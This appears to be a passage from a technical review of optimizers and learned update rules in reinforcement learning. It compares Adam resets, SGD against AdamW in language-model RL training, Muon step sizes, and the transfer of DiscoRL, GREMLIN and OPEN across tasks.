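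Resetting only the average of gradients did not help, resetting only the average of squares helped considerably, and resetting both worked best. This fits how long each average retains old gradients. The share left from before the change is $\beta^n$ after $n$ updates. The average of gradients has lost 97% of its old gradients after 33 updates of a period of 8,000, while 37% of the average of squares still comes from before the change after 1,000 updates.

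Ellis and colleagues found the opposite for full resets. In their DQN tests, full resets scored 23.5%, below ordinary Adam's 28.8%, and with PPO they did much worse than Adam. Full resets hurt PPO because it may make only 16 or 32 updates on each batch, and resetting this often loses most of the benefit of averaging. The first update after a full reset uses a single gradient and has size 1 for every weight, however noisy that gradient is. Once the averages have settled, pure noise would produce a typical update of only 0.23.

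The disagreement about DQN probably comes from differences in the Adam baseline. Ellis and colleagues repeated their test on the games that Asadi and colleagues had used. Their version of full resets roughly matched the published returns but did worse than their own Adam baseline, which suggests that they had tuned Adam better than Asadi and colleagues had. The evidence for restarting Adam's step count is therefore stronger than the evidence for erasing its moving averages, though it comes from few research groups.

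### Gradients from old targets

These repairs mainly concern the size of Adam's updates. An average of past gradients can also point in the wrong direction, a problem researchers call stale momentum. Suppose a value estimate is 0.2 and its TD target is 0.5, so the gradient pushes the estimate up. Some updates later, the estimate is 0.3, but the target has fallen to 0.1. The estimate should now go down, but the average of past gradients may still push it up.

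Emmanuel Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup proposed a correction for this in 2021. Asadi and colleagues describe it as using second derivatives to estimate how each old gradient would look now. To first order, a gradient $g_i$ that the agent computed at weights $w_i$ becomes

$$g_i + J_i\,(w_t - w_i)$$

at the current weights $w_t$, where $J_i$ contains the derivative of that gradient with respect to every weight. For TD learning, $J_i$ has to include the movement of the target as well as that of the prediction. In the example, the correction would replace the old gradient of −0.3 with the current one of 0.2. Asadi and colleagues consider the method too expensive for deep networks, since $J_i$ has an entry for every pair of weights.

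They also measured staleness directly, using the cosine similarity between Adam's average and the current gradient, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Over the 12 games, it averaged 0.389 just before a change of targets and −0.002 just after. The first figure may overstate the agreement, because the average in the paper's notation already includes the current gradient, so even a series of unrelated gradients would give $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. But including the current gradient should also have raised the second figure, so the notation may not match exactly what they measured.

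Relative timesteps keep Adam's old averages when the task changes, so if the method works, stale directions matter less than one might expect. Ellis and colleagues draw this conclusion from their DQN results. In language models, some researchers have gone further and removed momentum.

### SGD for language models

Reinforcement learning is now a common stage of language model training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks whether the answer is correct. Most of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO needs no value network.

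Researchers usually take AdamW for this stage from supervised training, where plain SGD does poorly on large Transformers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, tested whether that habit makes sense. They compared four optimizers that differ in two components:

| | No average of past gradients | Average of past gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Same step size for all weights | SGD | SGD with momentum |
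| Step size scaled for each weight | RMSProp | AdamW |

They trained two Qwen3 models and a Llama model on 35,000 mathematics problems for about 270 updates. The tests were MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, AMC (an easier competition), OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They limited answers to about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), as in training, or allowed 8,000. The average scores over the six tests, in percent, were:

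| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD did about as well as AdamW, although it has neither momentum nor separate step sizes for each parameter. On programming problems with Qwen3-1.7B, SGD was ahead by an average of 8.7 percentage points when the model had one attempt and 1.6 when it had ten. In a longer run of 500 updates on puzzles that grew harder as the model improved, SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points behind AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that neither component consistently helps.

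Small differences in the table mean little, because some of the tests are very short. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises that score by 3.3 points and the six-test average by 0.6. The 0.2-point gap between SGD and AdamW on Qwen3-8B is therefore smaller than the effect of a single problem. Mukherjee and colleagues also report one training run for each entry, without error bars.

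The large drop for SGD with momentum on Qwen3-8B comes entirely from AIME, where the model solved 13 of 60 problems after training with momentum and 30 after training with plain SGD. On the other four tests, SGD with momentum averaged 59.8 and plain SGD 58.6. When allowed 8,000 tokens, the same momentum-trained model solved 34 AIME problems. Its answers may have been too long for the lower limit, in which case the drop is weak evidence that momentum is harmful.

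Mukherjee and colleagues also used very different step sizes, $10^{-6}$ for AdamW and usually 0.1 for SGD. They tried five values for SGD on Qwen3-8B and found that 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well, 0.01 was too small, and 10 made training collapse. They report no such search for AdamW, so a better step size might have put AdamW ahead. But their main result only requires that SGD can train these models at all, and the learning curves support that.

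### Why SGD might be enough

Mukherjee and colleagues offer two measurements to explain the result, both from Qwen3-1.7B after 50 updates with AdamW. The first is the standard deviation across weights of $\sqrt{v}$, the term by which Adam divides each weight's update. It was $5.11 \times 10^{-6}$ in supervised fine-tuning and $2.29 \times 10^{-7}$ in reinforcement learning, about 22 times smaller. If $\sqrt{v}$ were nearly the same for every weight, a single step size would work as well as a separate one for each weight.

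This measurement does not establish that, because the standard deviation would also become 22 times smaller if every gradient did. The ratios between different weights' gradients would stay the same, and Adam's scaling corrects for those ratios. In a reinforcement learning run on programming problems, AdamW still gave different weights very different effective step sizes, ranging from about 0.1 to 100 but mostly between 1 and 10. SGD's success suggests that training did not require these differences.

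The second measurement compares the average of past gradients with the next gradient. Their cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues first removed the current gradient from Adam's average, so these figures avoid the possible distortion in the Atari measurement. But each figure comes from a single update and covers only the 430 million weights stored on one of four GPUs. A few weights with very large gradients can also dominate a cosine similarity, which may help explain why the supervised figure is so close to 1.

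A similarity near zero could mean that the best direction has changed since the earlier updates, which would make momentum stale. It could also mean that each gradient is mostly noise, since independent noise in so many dimensions has a similarity of almost exactly zero. Averaging gradients would harm training in the first case and might help in the second. One could distinguish the two cases by keeping the model fixed, collecting two separate batches of answers, and comparing their gradients. If their similarity were also near zero, noise would be enough to explain the result.

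The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a version of Muon without momentum, so each update depends only on the current batch of answers. The model's developers reason that the data distribution changes less from batch to batch in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. They did not run a controlled comparison with other optimizers.

### A contrary result

Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reported very poor results for SGD. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO for 300 updates and averaged the scores over seven mathematics tests, with eight answers per problem:

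| Model | AdamW | SGD | RMSProp | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.2 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.8 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 8.9 |

SGD's step size is the most likely explanation for its scores. Chen, Zhao and Wen searched step sizes between $10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but they do not name SGD among the optimizers they tuned. If SGD's step size was in that range, it was at least 5,000 times smaller than the 0.1 that Mukherjee and colleagues used, and the model would hardly have changed during training. The results table omits the untrained models' scores, which would have shown whether this happened.

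Step size is a weaker explanation for RMSProp's low scores, because its steps are normally about as large as AdamW's. In the earlier study, RMSProp had the best average in four of the six rows. The studies also started from different models. Chen, Zhao and Wen used base models, which have only been through pretraining, while Mukherjee and colleagues used Qwen3 models that could already write long chains of reasoning. A base model has more to learn, and simple optimizers may be less suited to that. Because the studies differ in both step size and starting model, they do not settle whether SGD works when training starts from a base model.

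Chen, Zhao and Wen also measured the gradients and found that those of each weight matrix became concentrated in fewer and fewer directions during reinforcement learning. This did not happen in supervised fine-tuning, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the real rewards with random ones. The change therefore depends on the reward and not only on training with the model's own answers. These measurements are better evidence that the two kinds of gradient differ than the snapshot at update 50, because they follow the gradients through training and include a control.

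### Muon and the size of the step

Muon should have trouble when the useful part of a gradient lies in a few directions, because its orthogonalized updates, like Celo2's, weight noisy directions about as much as useful ones. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame this effect for Muon's failures in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their alternative, Pion, suppresses the weak directions. They tested AdamW, Muon and Pion in reinforcement learning, all with a step size of $10^{-6}$, although the best value may differ between them.

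Muon did better in tasks with many steps. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent can take up to 50 actions and is rewarded only for completing the task, with a small penalty for invalid actions. They compared Muon at two step sizes with AdamW at a step size of $10^{-6}$, using GRPO and two related algorithms that give more detailed credit to individual actions.

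With the smallest model and five seeds per comparison, Muon's larger step size raised the success rate late in training by 11 percentage points under GRPO, 24 under GiGPO and 11 under GraphGPO. For GRPO alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 25 points, so that gain is uncertain. Muon's smaller step size, which should roughly correspond to AdamW's, gave less consistent results.

Ruan and colleagues then measured how far each optimizer moved the weights. At the larger step size, Muon's updates to the hidden matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's. They ran a further comparison under GiGPO with a version of Muon whose updates were about as large as AdamW's:

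| Optimizer | Update size relative to AdamW | Late success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 38.4 |
| Muon, larger step size | 3.53 | 65.6 |
| Muon, matched to AdamW | 0.80 | 25.5 |

Muon's advantage disappeared once its steps were no longer larger. This shows that equalizing directions is not enough by itself to produce the advantage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of equalizing, because matching the step sizes also changed how the update size varied between layers.

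In the same setup, AdamW under GiGPO sometimes worked well with a step size of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and above the agents lost nearly all their success. Muon may therefore help by making larger steps stable. With the 3-billion-weight model under GraphGPO, however, AdamW at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ had a late success rate of 94.0%, compared with 93.6% for Muon, and learned about as quickly overall.

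AdamW performed well at one step size and failed at another less than five times larger, and whether AdamW or Muon did better depended on how well each was tuned. Users cannot adjust the step sizes of VeLO, a learned optimizer, so it could fail to train an agent if its steps were a few times too large, even if its update directions were good.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The language model results do not imply that SGD would train a game-playing agent equally well. Asadi and colleagues state that plain SGD is ineffective in deep reinforcement learning, but they do not test this claim. Training is different when the policy starts as a pretrained network, for example in how often the policy earns a reward.

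Under GRPO, a question contributes to the policy gradient only if some of the sampled answers are right and others are wrong, because otherwise every advantage is zero. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ and gives four answers, as in the mathematics runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 88% for $p = 0.5$ and still 3.9% for $p = 0.01$, so even in the second case a batch of 256 questions would contain about ten useful groups. An agent acting at random on a Deep Sea grid with 20 moves succeeds about once in a million episodes. At that rate, a batch of 256 would contain a useful group about once in a thousand updates. Pretraining has therefore solved most of the exploration problem that no gradient-following optimizer can solve by itself.

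A pretrained network also changes much less than a game-playing agent's network. With a step size of $10^{-6}$ and 270 updates, AdamW can move a weight by roughly 0.0003 if every update goes in the same direction. In the game tests of Celo2, AdamW's best step size was 0.001 and each agent probably received about 39,000 updates, so the same calculation gives about 39 if the step size stays constant. The pretrained network needs only small adjustments to features it already has, whereas the agent has to form its features while its data and targets change. Plasticity loss also has little time to develop in a few hundred updates.

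On Qwen3-8B, SGD changed only about 0.01% of the weights by more than $10^{-5}$, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW's scaling amplifies small gradients whose effects would otherwise be lost to rounding. The model evidently did not need most of AdamW's changes to improve at mathematics. A network that starts from random weights probably could not learn a game by changing so few of them.

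Some sources of non-stationarity are also weaker or absent. GRPO has no value network, so there are no drifting TD targets, and the checking program judges answers the same way throughout training. Mukherjee and colleagues also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how much the data can change. When they used PPO, which does have a value network, they again found SGD and AdamW comparable, but on AMC the smaller model scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW.

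A pretrained model can still face sparse rewards if the task is hard enough. Ruan and colleagues used the same small Qwen2.5 model in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. Late in training, the model completed 0.8% of the tasks with AdamW and 68.9% with Muon at the larger step size. Partial scores gave the agent some guidance before it could complete a purchase. AdamW used the step size from ALFWorld, so part of the gap may again come from tuning.

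## DiscoRL, a learning rule discovered in reinforcement learning environments

VeLO's developers expected broader meta-training to help with reinforcement learning. Optim4RL and OPEN do not test this well, because they were meta-trained on only a narrow range of tasks. DiscoRL is a better test, because Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained it entirely on reinforcement learning, and the larger of its two versions learned from 103 environments. However, DiscoRL replaces the loss rather than the optimizer, so its results are only indirect evidence about VeLO's failure.

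### How DiscoRL trains an agent

A PPO agent's loss comes from formulas that people wrote. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network supplies the loss. The agent outputs action probabilities as usual, along with extra predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program records its rewards, action probabilities and predictions.
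2. The meta-network receives this record and outputs a target for each of the agent's outputs.
3. The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets.
4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss, and an ordinary optimizer such as Adam updates the agent's weights.

If $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$ are the targets for the action probabilities and the predictions, the main part of the loss has the form

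$$L(w) = D(\hat\pi,\, \pi_w) + D(\hat y,\, y_w)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. Suppose that an agent moves left or right with a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network's target for left is 0.8. If $D$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the network's scores for left and right is −0.3 and 0.3. This tells the optimizer to raise the score for left. How far the weights move depends on Adam and its step size.

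In the notation of the first section, DiscoRL changes the gradient $g_t$, while VeLO and OPEN change the rule $U$ that turns it into an update. DiscoRL's task is therefore easier in some ways. Adam still adjusts for gradient size and a user still chooses the step size, so DiscoRL could not fail because of badly sized steps, as VeLO may have. The meta-network also receives rewards and actions, so it can distinguish an agent that has never found a reward from one that has finished learning, even if both have gradients near zero.

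DiscoRL can also use a much larger network than OPEN, because its meta-network runs on the agent's experience instead of once for every weight. The meta-network has 754,778 parameters, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a conversion of the released rule to another programming framework. If DiscoRL transferred well, it would show that a learned rule can work across many kinds of reinforcement learning, but a learned optimizer might still not transfer as widely.

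### From toy environments to 103 tasks

DiscoRL's forerunner is Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Like DiscoRL, LPG learns both what an agent should predict and how the agent should learn from those predictions. Its meta-training took about ten billion steps of interaction, all in toy environments such as gridworlds and short chains of states. LPG could then train agents to play Atari games at a non-trivial level.

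For DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues replaced the toy environments with standard benchmarks. They ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. The meta-network started with random weights, so its targets were useless at first. They backpropagated through the agents' updates to work out how to change the meta-network so that the agents would perform better.

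The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world. They then added both sets to the meta-training distribution to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three benchmarks that neither had trained on: Crafter (the survival game on which Craftax-Classic is based), the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

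Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. It also performed well in environments with very different observations and actions from those in meta-training, and when training agents with many more weights on much more data.

They also found that performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience. This supports broader meta-training, but comparing Disco57 with Disco103 does not isolate the effect of variety. Disco103 was trained on nearly twice as many environments, and the new ones were more challenging. They may also have been more like the test tasks, since Crafter and NetHack generate their worlds at random, as ProcGen does. Measuring the effect of variety would require comparing two rules trained on the same number of environments with the same total experience,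 one on similar games and the other on a mixture.

Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that the best version of Disco57 used about 34 billion steps of experience, and that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Disco103's compute comes to about 170 core-months, well below VeLO's four thousand TPU-months, although the units are not quite comparable.

### Sparse rewards, reward sizes and sudden changes

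In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested the released Disco103 in small environments that each isolate one difficulty. In Deep Sea, the agent earns the reward only by moving right every time. With 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, and A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three reliably solved longer versions. Twelve moves is also the length at which the exact policy gradient for the first move starts to point away from the reward. A learned loss need not follow the policy gradient, but Disco103 had the same limit as the hand-designed algorithms.

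In a second test, each agent played 12,000 episodes, and Luo counted the runs in which it found the reward at least once. With 12 moves, A2C found it in all 15 runs and Disco103 in 11. The chance for an agent that always acts at random is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-12})^{12{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

so Disco103 found the reward less often than random play normally would. This could happen if training made moves to the right less likely before the agent had ever reached the reward. Meta-training on 103 environments evidently did not teach the rule to explore in this situation.

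Disco103 handled changes in reward size much better. In Catch, the game with a paddle and a falling ball, it kept at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The meta-network has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. When Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, the rule worked only with factors of 1 and above, so the memory helps Disco103 adjust to small rewards.

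Luo also reversed the effect of the agent's actions in the middle of training on Catch. Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN in adapting to the change came from how the agents handled old data, not from the learned rule. When the two agents stored different amounts of past experience, Disco103's average score after the change was 0.52 higher than DQN's, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. With equal storage, DQN scored 0.09 higher, and clearing the stored experience at the moment of the change increased its lead to 0.32.

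### GREMLIN and randomly generated environments

Human-designed environments are limited in number, and a rule may fit their habits. Gaspard tried to replace them with random neural networks, using DiscoRL's method. In each generated game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. A network with random, fixed weights computes the next state from the current state and the action. The reward is

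$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \ne a^*(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(s_{t+1})$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the action that a second random network prefers in state $s$. The first term costs the agent half a point whenever it chooses a different action. In the second term, a third random network $f$ scores the next state between −1 and 1. Because every step has a reward, the games contain nothing like Deep Sea.

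Most random games would be of little use for training, so Gaspard kept only those in which Double DQN, a variant of DQN, did better than repeating one action or a fixed sequence of actions. He meta-trained a rule with random starting weights on 16 of these games for 225 million steps, about 1/150 as many as Disco57. He then used the rule to train new agents for 4 million steps each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and DQN scores 100%, GREMLIN averaged between 88% and 98% on the three groups of training games, and 96% on four new games from the same generator.

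The six human-designed tasks were harder for it. Two were control problems: swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The others were Atari games in which the agent received the game's memory contents instead of images. The average returns of five agents were:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
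| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN did better than the untrained rule on every task, so meta-training on random environments can help on human-designed ones. But it never matched DQN. On a scale where the untrained rule scores 0% and DQN scores 100%, GREMLIN scored from 19% on Space Invaders to 65% on Acrobot. The drop from 96% suggests a rule meta-trained on one kind of reinforcement learning transfers only partly to another.

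Some of the drop probably also comes from how easy the generated games are. Gaspard selected games that a relative of DQN could learn within 65,536 steps. Many rules may score close to the maximum on such easy games, which would hide differences that show on harder tasks. GREMLIN's result comes from a single meta-training run, and Gaspard did not test whether more games, longer meta-training or a different selection would help.

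Disco103 did better than GREMLIN on five of the six tasks and at least as well on seven of GREMLIN's sixteen training games. These results are encouraging for broad meta-training, although Disco103 also had far more experience.

Disco103's result on Breakout is surprising, because Breakout was one of the 57 Atari games in its meta-training. In Gaspard's test, agents trained with Disco103 scored barely more than agents trained with the untrained rule. The test used the same game but a very different setup. Gaspard's agents had small networks, received memory contents instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, while the agents in DiscoRL's meta-training had between 20 and 200 million. All the learned rules also used Adam with a step size of 0.01 on every task. Disco103's score on Qbert rose from 327 to 874 between 500,000 and 4 million steps, so longer runs might have helped on Breakout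 too. A learned rule's success on a game from its meta-training evidently also depends on how closely the agent and the length of training match those in meta-training.

### Other ways of finding a rule

Transfer also depends on how researchers search for a rule. In 2025, Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared search methods on the same meta-training tasks, either Ant or the four MinAtar games. Besides evolution and code from o3-mini, they tried distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first. The second network was either the same size or half as wide, and it was trained on artificial inputs, without further play. They also tried symbolic distillation, in which a search program looks for a formula that imitates the first network.

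One of the rules they studied replaces part of PPO. PPO's objective for a single action is the same as

$$\rho_k A_k - \max\big(0,\; (\rho_k - \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,\, 1-c,\, 1+c))\, A_k\big)$$

The second term penalizes moving the policy too far. With $c = 0.2$, a probability ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 2, the penalty is $(1.5 - 1.2) \times 2 = 0.6$. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) computes this penalty with a small neural network that starts close to PPO's version.

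The language model's versions of LPO did significantly worse than the evolved network on the meta-training tasks, but did best on unfamiliar tasks. They closely resemble PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks, whereas the evolved network had more freedom to fit the few tasks it was trained on. Distilling the evolved network often improved its transfer slightly without harming its performance on the meta-training tasks.

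On a version of OPEN without memory, the language model failed badly, and much of the code it proposed produced errors. Symbolic distillation also failed. Distillation into a network of the same size slightly improved the transfer of the version meta-trained on MinAtar, but did not work for the version with memory. That optimizer runs for tens of thousands of updates in a real agent, but the imitation training used sequences of only 20 or 100 updates.

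Goldie, Wang and colleagues also meta-trained LPG on gridworlds and tested it on MinAtar. Distilled versions of LPG had higher average returns than the original, although the confidence intervals for the same-size version overlapped with the original's. The researchers suggest that distillation reduces overfitting.

Transfer can therefore improve without new environments. However, language-model code needs a good starting algorithm and settings tuned for each new task, and each result comes from a single meta-training run.

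### Teammates who are also learning

The environments discussed so far all have fixed rules. When two agents learn together, each one's updates change the other's environment, a form of non-stationarity absent from the meta-training of both DiscoRL and OPEN. Luo and Li tested Disco103 and OPEN on such tasks and compared them with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams that uses Adam. To test OPEN, they replaced Adam with it in the same program and kept everything else the same, so that comparison isolates the optimizer. Disco103, by contrast, also had a different loss, network and store of experience.

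In the wind task, one agent shields the other from the wind as they move together. In the navigation task, each agent must reach its own goal. In Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn rewards by delivering soup. Most results come from 12 matched sets of runs, but the long navigation results in the table come from four. Higher numbers are better.

| Task and measure | Adam (MAPPO) | OPEN | Disco103 |
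|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, gain in team return, 131,000 steps | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| Navigation, gain with unfamiliar teammates, 131,000 steps | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| Navigation, final team return, 1.05 million steps | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Overcooked, final team return, 262,000 steps | 18.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

OPEN stayed close to Adam on the first two tasks, so the presence of teammates that are also learning does not alone make it fail. In Overcooked, OPEN learned almost nothing, while Adam learned well in the same program. VeLO had a similar result on Ant, but OPEN was meta-trained entirely on reinforcement learning. The cause could be the reward, which is rare apart from small bonuses for useful intermediate steps, or a mismatch in run length or step size.

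Disco103 learned navigation slowly but caught up with MAPPO in long runs. In a larger set of 12 long runs, its final team return was 0.09 higher than MAPPO's, although the difference fell just short of significance in one of the two statistical tests. Disco103 was clearly worse at completing the task, with both of its agents reaching their goals in 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Its agents may have learned to stay near the goals instead of reaching them.

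A team's return can also rise even if one of its agents has not improved on its own. In one set of short navigation runs with Disco103, the team's return rose by 1.07. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with its teammate's original, untrained policy, and the return was 0.12 lower than before training. Nearly all of the improvement had come from the teammate and from the two agents adapting to each other.

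They place more weight on a test that paired Overcooked agents with ten unfamiliar partners, in which Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO scored 3.0. They conclude that Adam-based training produces rigid habits and that Disco103 keeps agents more flexible. The MAPPO agents collided with or blocked their partners in 28% of time steps, compared with 13% for the Disco103 agents.

The result looks different when divided by type of partner. Two of the ten were scripted cooks that can deliver soup by themselves, and the averages for the other eight follow from the published figures:

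| | Own teammate | Two scripted partners | Other eight partners | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (MAPPO) | 18.5 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Disco103 | 2.8 | 47.2 | 0.6 | 10.0 |

An untrained agent scored about 64 with the scripted cooks, more than either trained agent, because its partner did the work. Disco103's whole advantage over MAPPO comes from these two of the ten partners. The test therefore mostly measures how much an agent interferes with a competent partner, and an agent that has learned little may interfere less. That cannot be the full explanation, because OPEN's agents also learned almost nothing and still lost 6.6 points over all ten partners, compared with 3.4 for Disco103.

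Luo and Li also varied the source of the teammate's experience in the wind task. The teammate learned either by playing with the agent or in a separate copy of the environment. This made almost no difference to MAPPO's final return, but learning together gave an advantage of 0.17 with OPEN and 0.70 with Disco103. Both learned rules were therefore more sensitive than Adam to how their teammates learned. Luo and Li interpret this as a law that rules relying more on meta-learning depend more on shared experience, but three algorithms are too few to establish one, especially as Disco103 differs from the others in so many respects.

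### Shift within reinforcement learning

Even when meta-training consists of reinforcement learning, there is still a shift between kinds of reinforcement learning. For optimizers, the clearest case is OPEN in Overcooked, because the same program worked with a different optimizer. Broader meta-training appears to make the shift smaller. Disco103 learned something on nearly all of Gaspard's tasks, with agents much smaller than those it was meta-trained on, and did better than DQN on two of the tasks.

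Nobody knows how much of this would carry over to optimizers, because no optimizer has been meta-trained on as many environments as Disco103. Such an optimizer would have to learn the step sizes that DiscoRL leaves to Adam and the user, and cope with runs of very different lengths.
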